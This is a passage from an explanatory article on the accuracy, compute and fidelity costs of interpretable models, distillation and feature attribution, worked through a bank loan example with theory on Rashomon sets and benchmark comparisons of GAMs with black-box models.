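# The cost of explainability: what interpretable models, distillation and feature attribution cost in accuracy and compute

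## What does it cost to explain a model?

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules come from data rather than from a programmer. Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out why a model gave a particular output. Some models are short enough to read, but many of the most accurate are black boxes, whose computation is too large or tangled for a person to follow. Anyone who wants to understand a black box has to do extra work on it or replace it with a simpler model. These choices can lead to worse predictions, more computer time, or an explanation that misdescribes the model. Researchers have disagreed for about 25 years over how large these drawbacks are and whether they are avoidable.

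### A loan model and three ways to understand it

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It has records of 100,000 past loans, each with 20 features (income, existing debt, years in the current job and so on) and the eventual outcome. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the recorded outcomes. If the model gives a 20% chance of default to somebody who then defaults, one common loss, the squared error, is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If it had predicted 90%, the loss would have been 0.01.

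A large enough model can memorise its training records, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will classify new loans correctly. The bank therefore holds back 20,000 of the records from training and scores the finished model on those. Test accuracy is the share of these held-back loans that the model classifies correctly. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that when people weigh accuracy against interpretability, they nearly always mean test accuracy.

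Accuracy can make a model look better than it is, though. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that approves everybody is 95% accurate. Credit studies therefore often report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a defaulter) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.80 means that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk in 80% of such pairs. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does the model that approves everybody.

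Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Suppose the bank's black box is a small neural network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units each, and one output. It has 20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 12,100 weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a single prediction takes about 24,000 FLOPs. Training takes roughly three times as many per record. Fifty passes over 80,000 records therefore take about 290 billion FLOPs, which a decent laptop can do in under a minute.

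The bank now has three options if it wants to know what drives its decisions.

- It can build an interpretable model instead of the network. This might be a points card that adds up weights for a few features, or a short decision tree, which asks a series of yes/no questions and ends in a verdict. The model's own structure is the explanation.
- It can distil the network. The bank trains a small tree, the student, to imitate the outputs of the network, the teacher. It can then let the tree decide the loans, or leave the network in charge and read the tree as a guide to it.
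- It can leave the network alone and compute a feature attribution for each applicant, for example that existing debt raised the predicted risk by nine percentage points and income lowered it by four. This is a post hoc explanation: it comes after training and changes no prediction.

### Four separate costs

"Explainability is expensive" can mean that the model performs worse on new data, that it needs extra training or search once, that each explanation takes compute and time, or that the explanation is not faithful to the model. These meanings are quite distinct in the loan example.

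| What the bank does | Accuracy on new applicants | One-off compute | Compute per explanation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a short tree | May fall | Small for a quick method, large for an exhaustive search | Almost none | Exact, since the tree is the model |
| Distils, and the tree decides | May fall | Network plus tree | Almost none | Exact for the tree's decisions, partial for the network |
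| Distils, and the network decides | Unchanged | Network plus tree | Almost none | Partial |
| Attributes each prediction | Unchanged | Little or none beyond the network | Many reruns of the network | Varies with the method |

Short interpretable models take little compute to run, but the one-off search for a good one can take a lot. With 20 yes/no features, there are 7,220 different trees that check two features for each applicant, about 760 million that check three, and about 5 × 10¹⁸ that check four. A quick algorithm picks the feature that looks most useful at each step and never considers most of these trees. An algorithm that guarantees the best tree has to rule out the others, which it does in large batches by proving that no tree in a batch can be the best.

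Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, timed 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for few parts took significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". The baselines were also interpretable, so the result shows the extra training time involved in making an interpretable model smaller, not how interpretable models compare with black boxes. A bank would train each model once, so if a million people applied, the extra training time per applicant would be very small.

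Feature attribution adds computation later, when a prediction is explained. Many methods rerun the model on altered copies of the application to see how the output changes. If a method needs 2,000 copies, explaining one applicant's score takes about 48 million FLOPs, against 24,000 for the score itself. A network this small can do that in milliseconds, but for a model that takes one second to answer, 2,000 reruns take more than half an hour if they run one after another. Shapley values, which average a feature's added effect over every order in which the features could be revealed, can require far more than 2,000 reruns.

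The most disputed drawback of explanations is their imperfect fidelity to the model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that users cannot trust it. This conclusion seems a little too strong for the loan case, because the bank can run both the network and the explaining tree and see for which applicants they disagree.

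A harder problem is that a stand-in model can match the original's scores closely while using a factor that the original does not, and comparing their scores would not reveal this. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, saw that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

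The table lists accuracy as "may fall" because interpretable models are not less accurate by definition. Grote and Buchholz count a trade-off as genuine only if the two goals cannot both be met and neither option is at least as good as the other in every respect that matters. If a points card matches the network's AUC on the held-back loans, the first condition fails and the bank can use the card.

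### Interpretability has no unit

Laboratories can compare AUC, FLOPs and the rate of agreement between two models, but they have no comparable number for interpretability. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition can exist. The problem remains with newer systems. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) found no precise technical definition of which parts of a model's computation count as interpretable, so it proposed two rough tests. The first is whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that part alone. The second is whether training pushed that part to imitate human writing or to look good to people.

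Most studies count the parts of the model instead. For a decision tree, they count nodes (questions plus verdicts), so a full tree three questions deep has 15. For a linear model such as the points card, they count the nonzero coefficients. Rudin justifies counting on the grounds that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two, but warns in the same paper that brevity helps in some domains and not in others.

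Counts of nodes and weights also can't be converted into a common measure of interpretability. Nobody can say whether a 15-node tree is easier to understand than a card with nine non-zero weights. Billa and colleagues treat interpretability as not objectively comparable across different kinds of model, and compare their 16 methods mainly on predictive performance.

Simulatability is a more direct proxy: whether someone who has seen the explanation can predict what the model will do. *ConSim* (2025) automates the test by replacing the person with a language model and measuring how often its predictions match the outputs of the model under study. This makes the test practical to run at scale, but it assumes that explanations that help a language model also help a loan officer.

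Proxies can also mislead. *Clarity* (2026) examined concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts (such as the wing colour of a bird in a photograph) and then use those concepts to predict the answer. In one comparison, the high-accuracy model activated many concepts that did not match the human annotations of the image. Models with similar scores on a standard measure of concept accuracy also differed a lot in how few concepts they used and how often those concepts were right. Similarly, the bank could have a model that does well on any count of parts because it uses only three concepts, even though the one named "stable income" really tracks the applicant's age.

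### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

The best-known early statement on this question is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes that a fairly simple equation generated the data and estimates its coefficients, while the other treats the mechanism as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts. Breiman defended the second culture, which he estimated included 2% of statisticians.

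Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. In a study of delays in criminal trials, he had shown a large tree to a group of Colorado judges and overheard one tell another that a split singling out a slow district came as no surprise. He gave random forests, which grow 50 or 100 randomly varied trees and combine their predictions by vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

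The gap in test error behind those grades varies a good deal between datasets. A single tree misclassified 12.4% of letters and a forest 3.4%. The error rates were 5.9% and 2.9% on a breast cancer dataset, and nearly equal on a diabetes dataset, at 25.3% and 24.2%. Breiman nevertheless drew a general conclusion, the "Occam dilemma", named after the principle that simpler explanations are better: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, which is more or less the approach of post hoc explanation.

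Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman's simple models were too weak a sample. He used linear models and trees from CART, a method he had co-developed in 1984, which chooses its splits by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall. His figures show that forests beat CART trees, but not whether they beat every readable tree. Rudin also argues that where many different models fit about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them, and that this tends to happen with noisy problems, where identical features can lead to different outcomes. Breiman's results partly fit this argument. The forest won easily on pictures of letters, which each have one right answer, but barely won on diabetes, which is noisy. Lending looks more like diabetes, since two applicants with the same 20 features can have different outcomes.

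On 10 August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning, briefed the bidders with slides (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*) that include a chart plotting techniques, from deep learning to decision trees, by prediction accuracy and explainability.

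The chart has no data behind it. The slide has the word "notional" next to "explainability", and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) also calls it a notional graph. The label was still there when Turek, Gunning's successor, showed the chart in a later talk, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Rudin had already complained that no data generated the figure and that neither axis has a scale, and asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network. Rudin wrongly attributes the chart to the call for proposals, whose six captioned figures do not include it, but the criticism stands. DARPA could not have plotted real values for explainability at the time, because the same call describes measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research challenge in its own right.

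Similar drawings spread anyway, sometimes without the caveat. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), a survey, included such a curve and stated that it "quantifies the general relationship" between the two properties. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) collected a number of these schemes and found that they largely agreed, but that nobody had validated them on real data or with the people who use the models.

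One study measured the accuracy of five common classes of algorithm, from linear regression to deep neural networks, on two datasets and asked users how well they could understand each one. The trade-off between performance and perceived explainability was much less gradual than diagrams of it suggest, and its shape changed with the complexity of the data.

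## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

A simple mathematical argument supports the downward slope in those drawings. All the models that the bank could train, including every network of a certain size and every decision tree, form a large class, and the interpretable models form a smaller class inside it. The interpretable model that best fits the loan records also belongs to the large class, so the best fit in the large class is at least as good, and usually better. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) use these nested classes to study the trade-off without defining interpretability. They assume only that somebody can sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data.

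The argument holds for error on the training records, and for the error of the best model in each class on new applicants. But the bank has to identify that model from limited data, and a large class gives it more ways to choose badly.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error on new data into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which more data can't reduce. The estimation error is the extra error that arises because the bank chose its model using a limited sample. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck.

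Suppose the best possible network misclassifies 20% of new applicants and the best possible points card misclassifies 21%. If overfitting to the bank's records adds 4 percentage points to the network's error and 1 to the card's, the trained card misclassifies 22% of new applicants and the trained network 24%, although a more accurate network exists.

More data can reverse this. In the usual worst-case theory, estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so four times the data halves it. If both models follow that rule, they are equally accurate at nine times the data, and the network is more accurate beyond that.

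| Loan records | Network's error | Points card's error |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 20 + 4 = 24% | 21 + 1 = 22% |
| 4 times as many | 20 + 2 = 22% | 21 + 0.5 = 21.5% |
| 9 times as many | 20 + 1.33 = 21.33% | 21 + 0.33 = 21.33% |
| 16 times as many | 20 + 1 = 21% | 21 + 0.25 = 21.25% |

The theory also limits estimation error. Every model has a gap between its error on the sample and its true error. These gaps can make the trained model look better than it is and the best model look worse than it is, so the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap. A standard result is that, for a class of N models and n records, the largest gap is below √((ln N + 3.7) / (2n)) with 95% probability.

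With 20 yes/no features, there are about 115,000 trees that check two features for each applicant, counting the different ways to fill in the verdicts, and about 3.5 × 10²³ that check four. With 1,000 records, the largest gap is at most 8.8 points for the two-feature trees and 17 for the four-feature trees. With 80,000 records, the limits are 1.0 and 1.9 points. The limit only about doubles for the larger class because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models in the class. For classes with infinitely many models, such as neural networks, the VC dimension takes the place of the logarithm. It is the largest number of records that the class can label in every possible way.

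Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. If there is far more data than the full model class needs, estimation error is negligible, and restricting the choice to interpretable models loses accuracy equal to the difference in approximation error, which may be large or close to zero. If data is scarcer, considering only interpretable models can guard against overfitting and so improve accuracy. This fits Grote and Buchholz's view that people can often settle the conflict with evidence rather than a value judgement once they have specified the task and its purpose.

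A bank with plenty of records therefore mainly needs to know whether some interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the best model of any kind.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman noticed that many datasets have a crowd of quite different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a theory of when simple, accurate models exist. For a class of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

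R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

where L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best loan model misclassifies 20% of the training records and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the set.

The "true" Rashomon set is defined by error on the whole population. If it contains a points card, the bank can search only among points cards and add at most θ to its error, apart from estimation error. The bank can't check this condition directly because it doesn't know the population error.

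To explain why the set might contain a points card, Semenova and colleagues first suppose that the simple class is chosen at random. If 1% of 100,000 models are good and the simple class is a random sample of 526 from the 100,000, their guarantee that the simple class does nearly as well as the full class holds with 99% probability. They call this example artificial, since nobody picks a simple class at random.

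Their own measurements show that chance alone does little to explain why accurate simple models exist. On 38 datasets, they estimated the Rashomon ratio for seven-question decision trees, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The large ratios were around 10⁻³⁷%. With a ratio that small, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models to have a 99% chance of including a good one, far more than the number of four-question trees on 20 features. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that simple models lie near good ones.

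### When a simple model has to exist

The main existence theorem supplies that reason as an assumption. It treats each model as a point in a space, where the distance between two points is how much the models' predictions differ. A ball of radius δ is the set of all models within distance δ of some central model. The argument needs four conditions:

- **Nesting:** the simple class is part of the complex class.
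- **Closeness:** every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ.
- **Smoothness:** if two models are close, their losses are close too. The difference in loss is at most some constant K times the distance.
- **Room:** the Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of radius δ.

The packing number is the largest number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside the Rashomon set. The centre of each ball is a good complex model, so by closeness the ball also contains a simple model. This simple model is good too, because the ball lies inside the set. The balls do not overlap, so each contains a different simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the packing number.

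Suppose, for example, that a single number describes each model, the good models are those from 0 to 11, and every model has a simple one within 1 of it. Five separate intervals of width 2 fit between 0 and 11, and each contains a simple model within 1 of its midpoint, so at least five good models are simple.

The balls fit because the loss is smooth. With squared error and predicted risks between 0 and 1, K is 2. Suppose the best network has a loss of 0.150 and θ is 0.010. If a points card's predicted risks differ from the network's by half a percentage point on average, its loss is at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.010 higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set. The misclassification rate is not smooth, because moving a predicted risk from 49% to 51% can make a correct classification wrong.

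The same calculation suggests that the conclusion depends mostly on closeness. If the best network has a simple neighbour within θ/K, a good simple model exists however small the rest of the set is. A large set multiplies the number of such models. It also helps when only some of the good models have a simple neighbour, since one is enough. Anyone who doubts closeness can therefore doubt the conclusion. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that without closeness the simple models could all sit in another part of the space, and that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

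Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that simple models can reasonably be expected to come close to complex ones in accuracy. They reason that shallow trees approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted model, which adds up many small trees, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that single tree may be much too deep to read.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how deep a decision tree must be to approximate a fixed yes/no classifier. They prove that if the tree's questions come from a reasonably simple family, exactly one of three things is true. Either trees cannot approximate the classifier to every desired accuracy, or they can but no formula based on the accuracy limits the depth they need, or some fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution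 of data.

Their example is a ball, which in two dimensions is a circle. On a plot of applicants' income and debt, for instance, the classifier would approve everyone inside the circle.

- If the tree can only ask about debt, it fails, because applicants with the same debt can be inside or outside the circle.
- If the tree can ask which side of any straight line an applicant is on, it can trace the circle with a polygon. The more the applicants crowd around the edge, the more sides the polygon is likely to need, without limit.
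- If there is an empty ring just outside the circle, a polygon can run through the ring and classify everybody correctly with a fixed number of questions. A narrower ring requires more of them.

How closely a decision tree can match a less interpretable model depends on the data and on which tests the tree can use. Even a tree of fixed depth might require 50 tests for one prediction, too many to be useful to a loan officer.

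### What noise changes

It also matters how many good models a typical dataset has. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that there are often many because outcomes are partly random. For example, whether somebody repays a loan may depend on an illness or job loss that no application form could predict.

1. Noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
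2. When the loss varies more, training error is a poorer guide to error on new data, so overfitting becomes more likely.
3. The analyst sees the overfitting on held-back data and switches to a simpler class. When the team added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that did best on held-back data fell.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is good. Allowing trees one more question adds bad trees faster than good ones. The team proved this under certain assumptions about the features and verdicts, and observed the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

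The analyst ends up with a simpler class of models that does at least as well on held-out data as the original class, and good models are relatively common in it. Noise also made good models more common when the class stayed the same. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set (the set of good models) rests mostly on experiments.

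The third step also depends on how much data the analyst has. Noise causes overfitting when records are limited, but an analyst with many more records from the same noisy process would have less reason to simplify.

In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues work out how much simpler the best model becomes when labels are noisy. If chance flips each label with probability ρ, a model with error e on the clean data has error (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ on the noisy data. The difference between any two models' errors is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% of labels flipped, a complex model's error rises from 10% to 26% and a simple model's from 14% to 28.4%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4.

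Many methods for building small trees charge a penalty λ for each leaf, so an extra split is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than λ. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, where ρ is below 0.5, the noise shrinks every reduction in error by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. The best tree on noisy data is therefore the same as the best tree on clean data with the larger penalty λ/(1 − 2ρ). A penalty of 0.01 acts like 0.017 when ρ is 0.2 and like 0.05 when ρ is 0.4. As a result, the best tree on noisy data never has more leaves than the best tree on clean data.

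The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, but salaried applicants are probably more predictable than self-employed ones. It also limits the argument from noise, because noise narrows the gap without closing it. With enough records, the bank would still find the complex model 2.4 points ahead.

### Rudin's reply to Breiman

In the 2025 reply, Rudin uses this theory to argue that the Rashomon effect undermines Breiman's Occam dilemma. Breiman himself had used the effect to criticise statisticians who infer causes from a fitted equation, because two of them could fit equally good equations and reach different conclusions.

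Rudin uses age to illustrate the complaint that Breiman's simple models were too weak. A linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for each extra year. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature, so the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, and a person can still read the curve from a plot.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman's 2001 paper that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin argues that it is the norm.

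Rudin's own example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City from records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear method for predicting probabilities. The simpler models also let the team discuss the results with power engineers, whose comments helped correct the data. The two projects are good counterexamples to a universal trade-off, but it takes benchmarks on many datasets to show whether they are typical.

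### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin concedes that the Rashomon effect may be smaller where there is little noise, and that neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Rudin and colleagues note that if a complicated function generates the labels with no randomness, the Rashomon set can be extremely small.

Estimation error supports the same conclusion. When the best model in a class makes almost no mistakes, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of records, faster than the square-root rule. Dziugaite and colleagues observe that this can outweigh the advantage of a smaller class. Some noiseless problems are still easy, such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose classes are so far apart that almost any method does well.

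Language does not fit this account as well. Rudin counts it as a problem without noise, but language models learn by predicting the next word, and the same opening can continue in many ways. That makes the problem noisy by Rudin's own definition, yet very large networks perform best on it, probably because no small model comes close to the good ones and the huge amount of text keeps estimation error low. If so, noise is not enough to make small, simple models competitive when none of them can closely approximate a good model.

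A good simple model may also be very hard to find, even if one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three lists of conditions. The rule predicts that an applicant will repay if they meet every condition on at least one list: they have a high income and low debt, they own a home and have been in their job a long time, or they are an existing customer and have missed no payments. Even if a rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find one in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

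The search becomes manageable if the bank accepts a longer form of the rule. Taking every combination of one condition from each list turns the rule into a checklist of eight items, such as "high income or homeowner or existing customer", and an applicant has to satisfy all eight. A fast algorithm can learn such checklists by starting with every possible item and deleting any that a borrower who repaid does not satisfy. With 20 yes/no features, it starts with 64,000 items, and many may remain at the end. It also needs more records, because the number required grows with the cube of the number of features, while the number needed to learn the short rule is roughly proportional to the number of features. In this example, requiring a readable rule increases the computation needed but does not reduce accuracy.

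Results like this concern the worst case, and real datasets are often easier. For a well-known loan dataset, Rudin and colleagues computed a decision tree with seven leaves in 8.1 seconds. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the best black-box models.

Semenova and colleagues also suggest a quick way to decide whether a search is worthwhile, which is to run several standard algorithms and check whether they perform about equally well. Across their 38 datasets, when the Rashomon ratio was large, the training results of five algorithms were within about five percentage points of each other. Similar results are useful evidence, but they don't guarantee that a search will succeed, and a five-point difference is large for a bank.

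The existence argument does not extend to copying a black box. Rudin and colleagues accept that approximating an existing model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and fit. The labels come from the black box itself, so they contain no noise, and the student model has to match that particular function even though many others would predict the real outcomes equally well.

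## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose in practice?

In theory the loss can be large, zero or negative, so its usual size has to be measured. Early measurements were encouraging. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts that the statistician David Hand found simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. For example, if always guessing the most common outcome is wrong 50% of the time, a complex model is wrong 20% of the time and a simple one 23%, the simple model delivers 90% of the complex model's improvement over guessing. The difference might still matter to a bank, because the simple model makes 3,000 more mistakes per 100,000 applicants.

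Both kinds of model have improved a lot since Hand's comparison, and the interpretable ones now go well beyond scorecards and quickly built trees.

### How the best interpretable models for tables work

For the bank's loans, a GAM has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + … + f₂₀(years in job),

where p is the predicted chance of default and each f is a curve that the bank can plot. The left-hand side, the log-odds, turns a probability into a number that can take any value, so that contributions can simply add up. If b is −2.0, an applicant with no other contributions has a 12% risk. If debt then adds 0.8, income subtracts 0.3 and the other features subtract 0.1 between them, the total is −1.6 and the risk is 17%.

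An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from many small trees:

1. It starts with the same prediction for everybody.
2. It fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using income alone, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the income curve.
3. It does the same for debt and for every other feature in turn, then goes back to income and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.
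4. It looks for pairs of features that explain some of the error left over, and fits a small two-way table to each of the best few.

Models with thousands of trees are usually black boxes, but this one is interpretable because each tree in the main cycle uses only one feature. All the trees that use income, for example, add up to a single curve. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), averaging several shallow trees at each step generally gives better results than other ways of fitting the curves.

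An EBM leaves out any effect that depends on three or more features together. If high debt is dangerous only for self-employed people who have recently moved house, no set of curves and pairwise tables can represent that exactly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that GAMs lose performance on datasets where such interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

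An optimal sparse decision tree, by contrast, consists entirely of interactions. The algorithm searches for the tree that minimizes training error plus a penalty for each leaf, and it proves that no other tree does better. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 and the best tree so far has seven leaves and 28% error, for a total of 0.315. If a half-built tree already has six leaves, and its finished leaves misclassify 29% of all records, its total can't fall below 0.32, so the algorithm can discard every tree that begins that way. It can also stop splitting any leaf that misclassifies less than 0.5% of all records, because the penalty for another leaf would exceed any reduction in error.

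These proofs require yes/no features, and a column such as income can produce a separate question for every value ("above £30,000?", "above £30,100?"). Billa and colleagues explain that recent versions therefore use a set of black-box models to guide the search, which cuts the computation substantially. The bank would train these models before the search and discard them afterwards.

### One small tree on credit data

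The best-known result for such trees uses data that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released for a 2018 competition to explain black-box models. Rudin and colleagues write that the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed for this data. The task is to predict default from 23 features of people's credit histories. Rudin and colleagues' seven-leaf tree, mentioned earlier, was trained on this data and is right about 72% of the time on both the training and the test records.

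| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven-leaf optimal tree | about 72% |
| Sparse GAM with 11 features | 72.4% ± 1.2 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (adds up sub-scores) | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |

The figures after the ± sign show how much accuracy varied between test samples. This spread is about two points, so the order of the models in the table means little. But there is clearly no large gap in accuracy, and an interpretable model scored highest. AUC was also similar across models, at 0.79 for the boosted trees, the neural network and the sparse GAM, and 0.81 for the additive risk model.

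I would not generalise far from this case, though.

Every method in the table reaches about the same performance, which suggests that there is little more to learn from the records. Theory predicts that simple models will do well on noisy data of this kind. Rudin and colleagues note that the dataset seems to cover an unusually difficult group of borrowers with a high risk of default. A tree with seven leaves can also assign at most seven risk levels, which is enough to approve or refuse a loan but too coarse for a bank that wants to rank applicants or set interest rates.

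The models also show the Rashomon effect, because they rely on the features to different degrees. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% and the logistic regression's by 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised them by 3% and 23%, respectively. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* describes a similar problem within a single family of models.

 
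That 2020 comparison found that different GAM algorithms can lead to different insights from the same data.

### A limit of seven parts

Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared interpretable "white box" models with black boxes on 90 datasets with two possible outcomes. The white boxes were limited to decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with at most seven parts. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and nonlinear support vector machines, along with trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 parts. On each dataset, the researchers compared the best model of each kind by its F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

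The best black box beat the best white box on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. The difference was small on most datasets, but the black box was very far ahead on a few and the white box was well ahead on a few others. The black boxes' advantage tended to be larger where a straight boundary could not separate the two classes, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, the team's own popular account of the study, reverses this result. It reports that a white box could replace a black box without any loss of accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. In the study, the black box did better on 69% of the datasets, and the white box matched or beat it on the remaining 31%. The popular claim might still be roughly right if a small loss counts as no loss, but the study doesn't report how often the loss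 was small.

The design biases the comparison in both directions. The team picked the best white box and the best black box by test score, which favours the black boxes because there were more of them. The white boxes also included no GAMs. On the other hand, the black boxes did not include boosted trees, which are usually among the strongest models for tabular data. The result is best read as the accuracy lost by limiting a model to seven parts, so a bank that can accept 20 plotted curves would need a different comparison.

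### GAMs against black boxes

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Poor tuning can easily determine the result of such a comparison, so they searched widely for good settings, using 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

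Because of the word "strict", the conclusion rules out only the idea that a model must be a black box to be accurate. Black boxes can still be somewhat better on average. Kruschel and colleagues also judged how readable the models' plots were. Billa and colleagues report that no other GAM beat EBMs or IGANN, a GAM that uses small neural networks for its curves, on both accuracy and readability. They also point out that decision trees ranked low on the interpretability criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that trees are easy to interpret.

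A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on 430 datasets, and found that neither consistently performed better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, as the theory of estimation error suggests, but this advantage narrowed over time.

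Results from so many different teams are hard to combine. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, highlights the review's finding that 76–97% of the variation in relative performance lay between papers. Much of this variation may come from the datasets, because each paper used its own, so the blog goes too far in concluding that the outcome depends mainly on who ran the comparison. The finding is still a good reason to prefer studies that run every model under the same rules.

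### Choosing among interpretable models

Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with each other, not with black boxes. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets where the target is a number, such as a price, and seven methods on 79 datasets with a yes/no target. Their results show how much accuracy a bank might lose by picking the wrong interpretable method.

For numerical targets, the choice of model matters a good deal. EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, IGANN, and a linear model with added squares and products of features. Decision trees and plain linear models ranked lower. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN also ranked highest when the test records had target values in a range missing from the training data.

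For yes/no targets such as loan default, EBMs had a slight lead. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank clearly, except for naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent and did poorly. The team tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how far the classes overlap. This worked for numerical targets but hardly at all for yes/no ones, so the bank would have to try several methods.

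In the same study, optimal trees took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary decision trees, but they were much smaller. The ordinary trees were slightly more accurate, perhaps because they could grow larger and did not need yes/no features. Billa and colleagues capped each final training run at 300 seconds on a single processor core, so even with the hundredfold increase, a run takes only minutes. The extra time would matter mainly to a bank that retrained thousands of models every night.

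### Against the strongest models of 2025 and 2026

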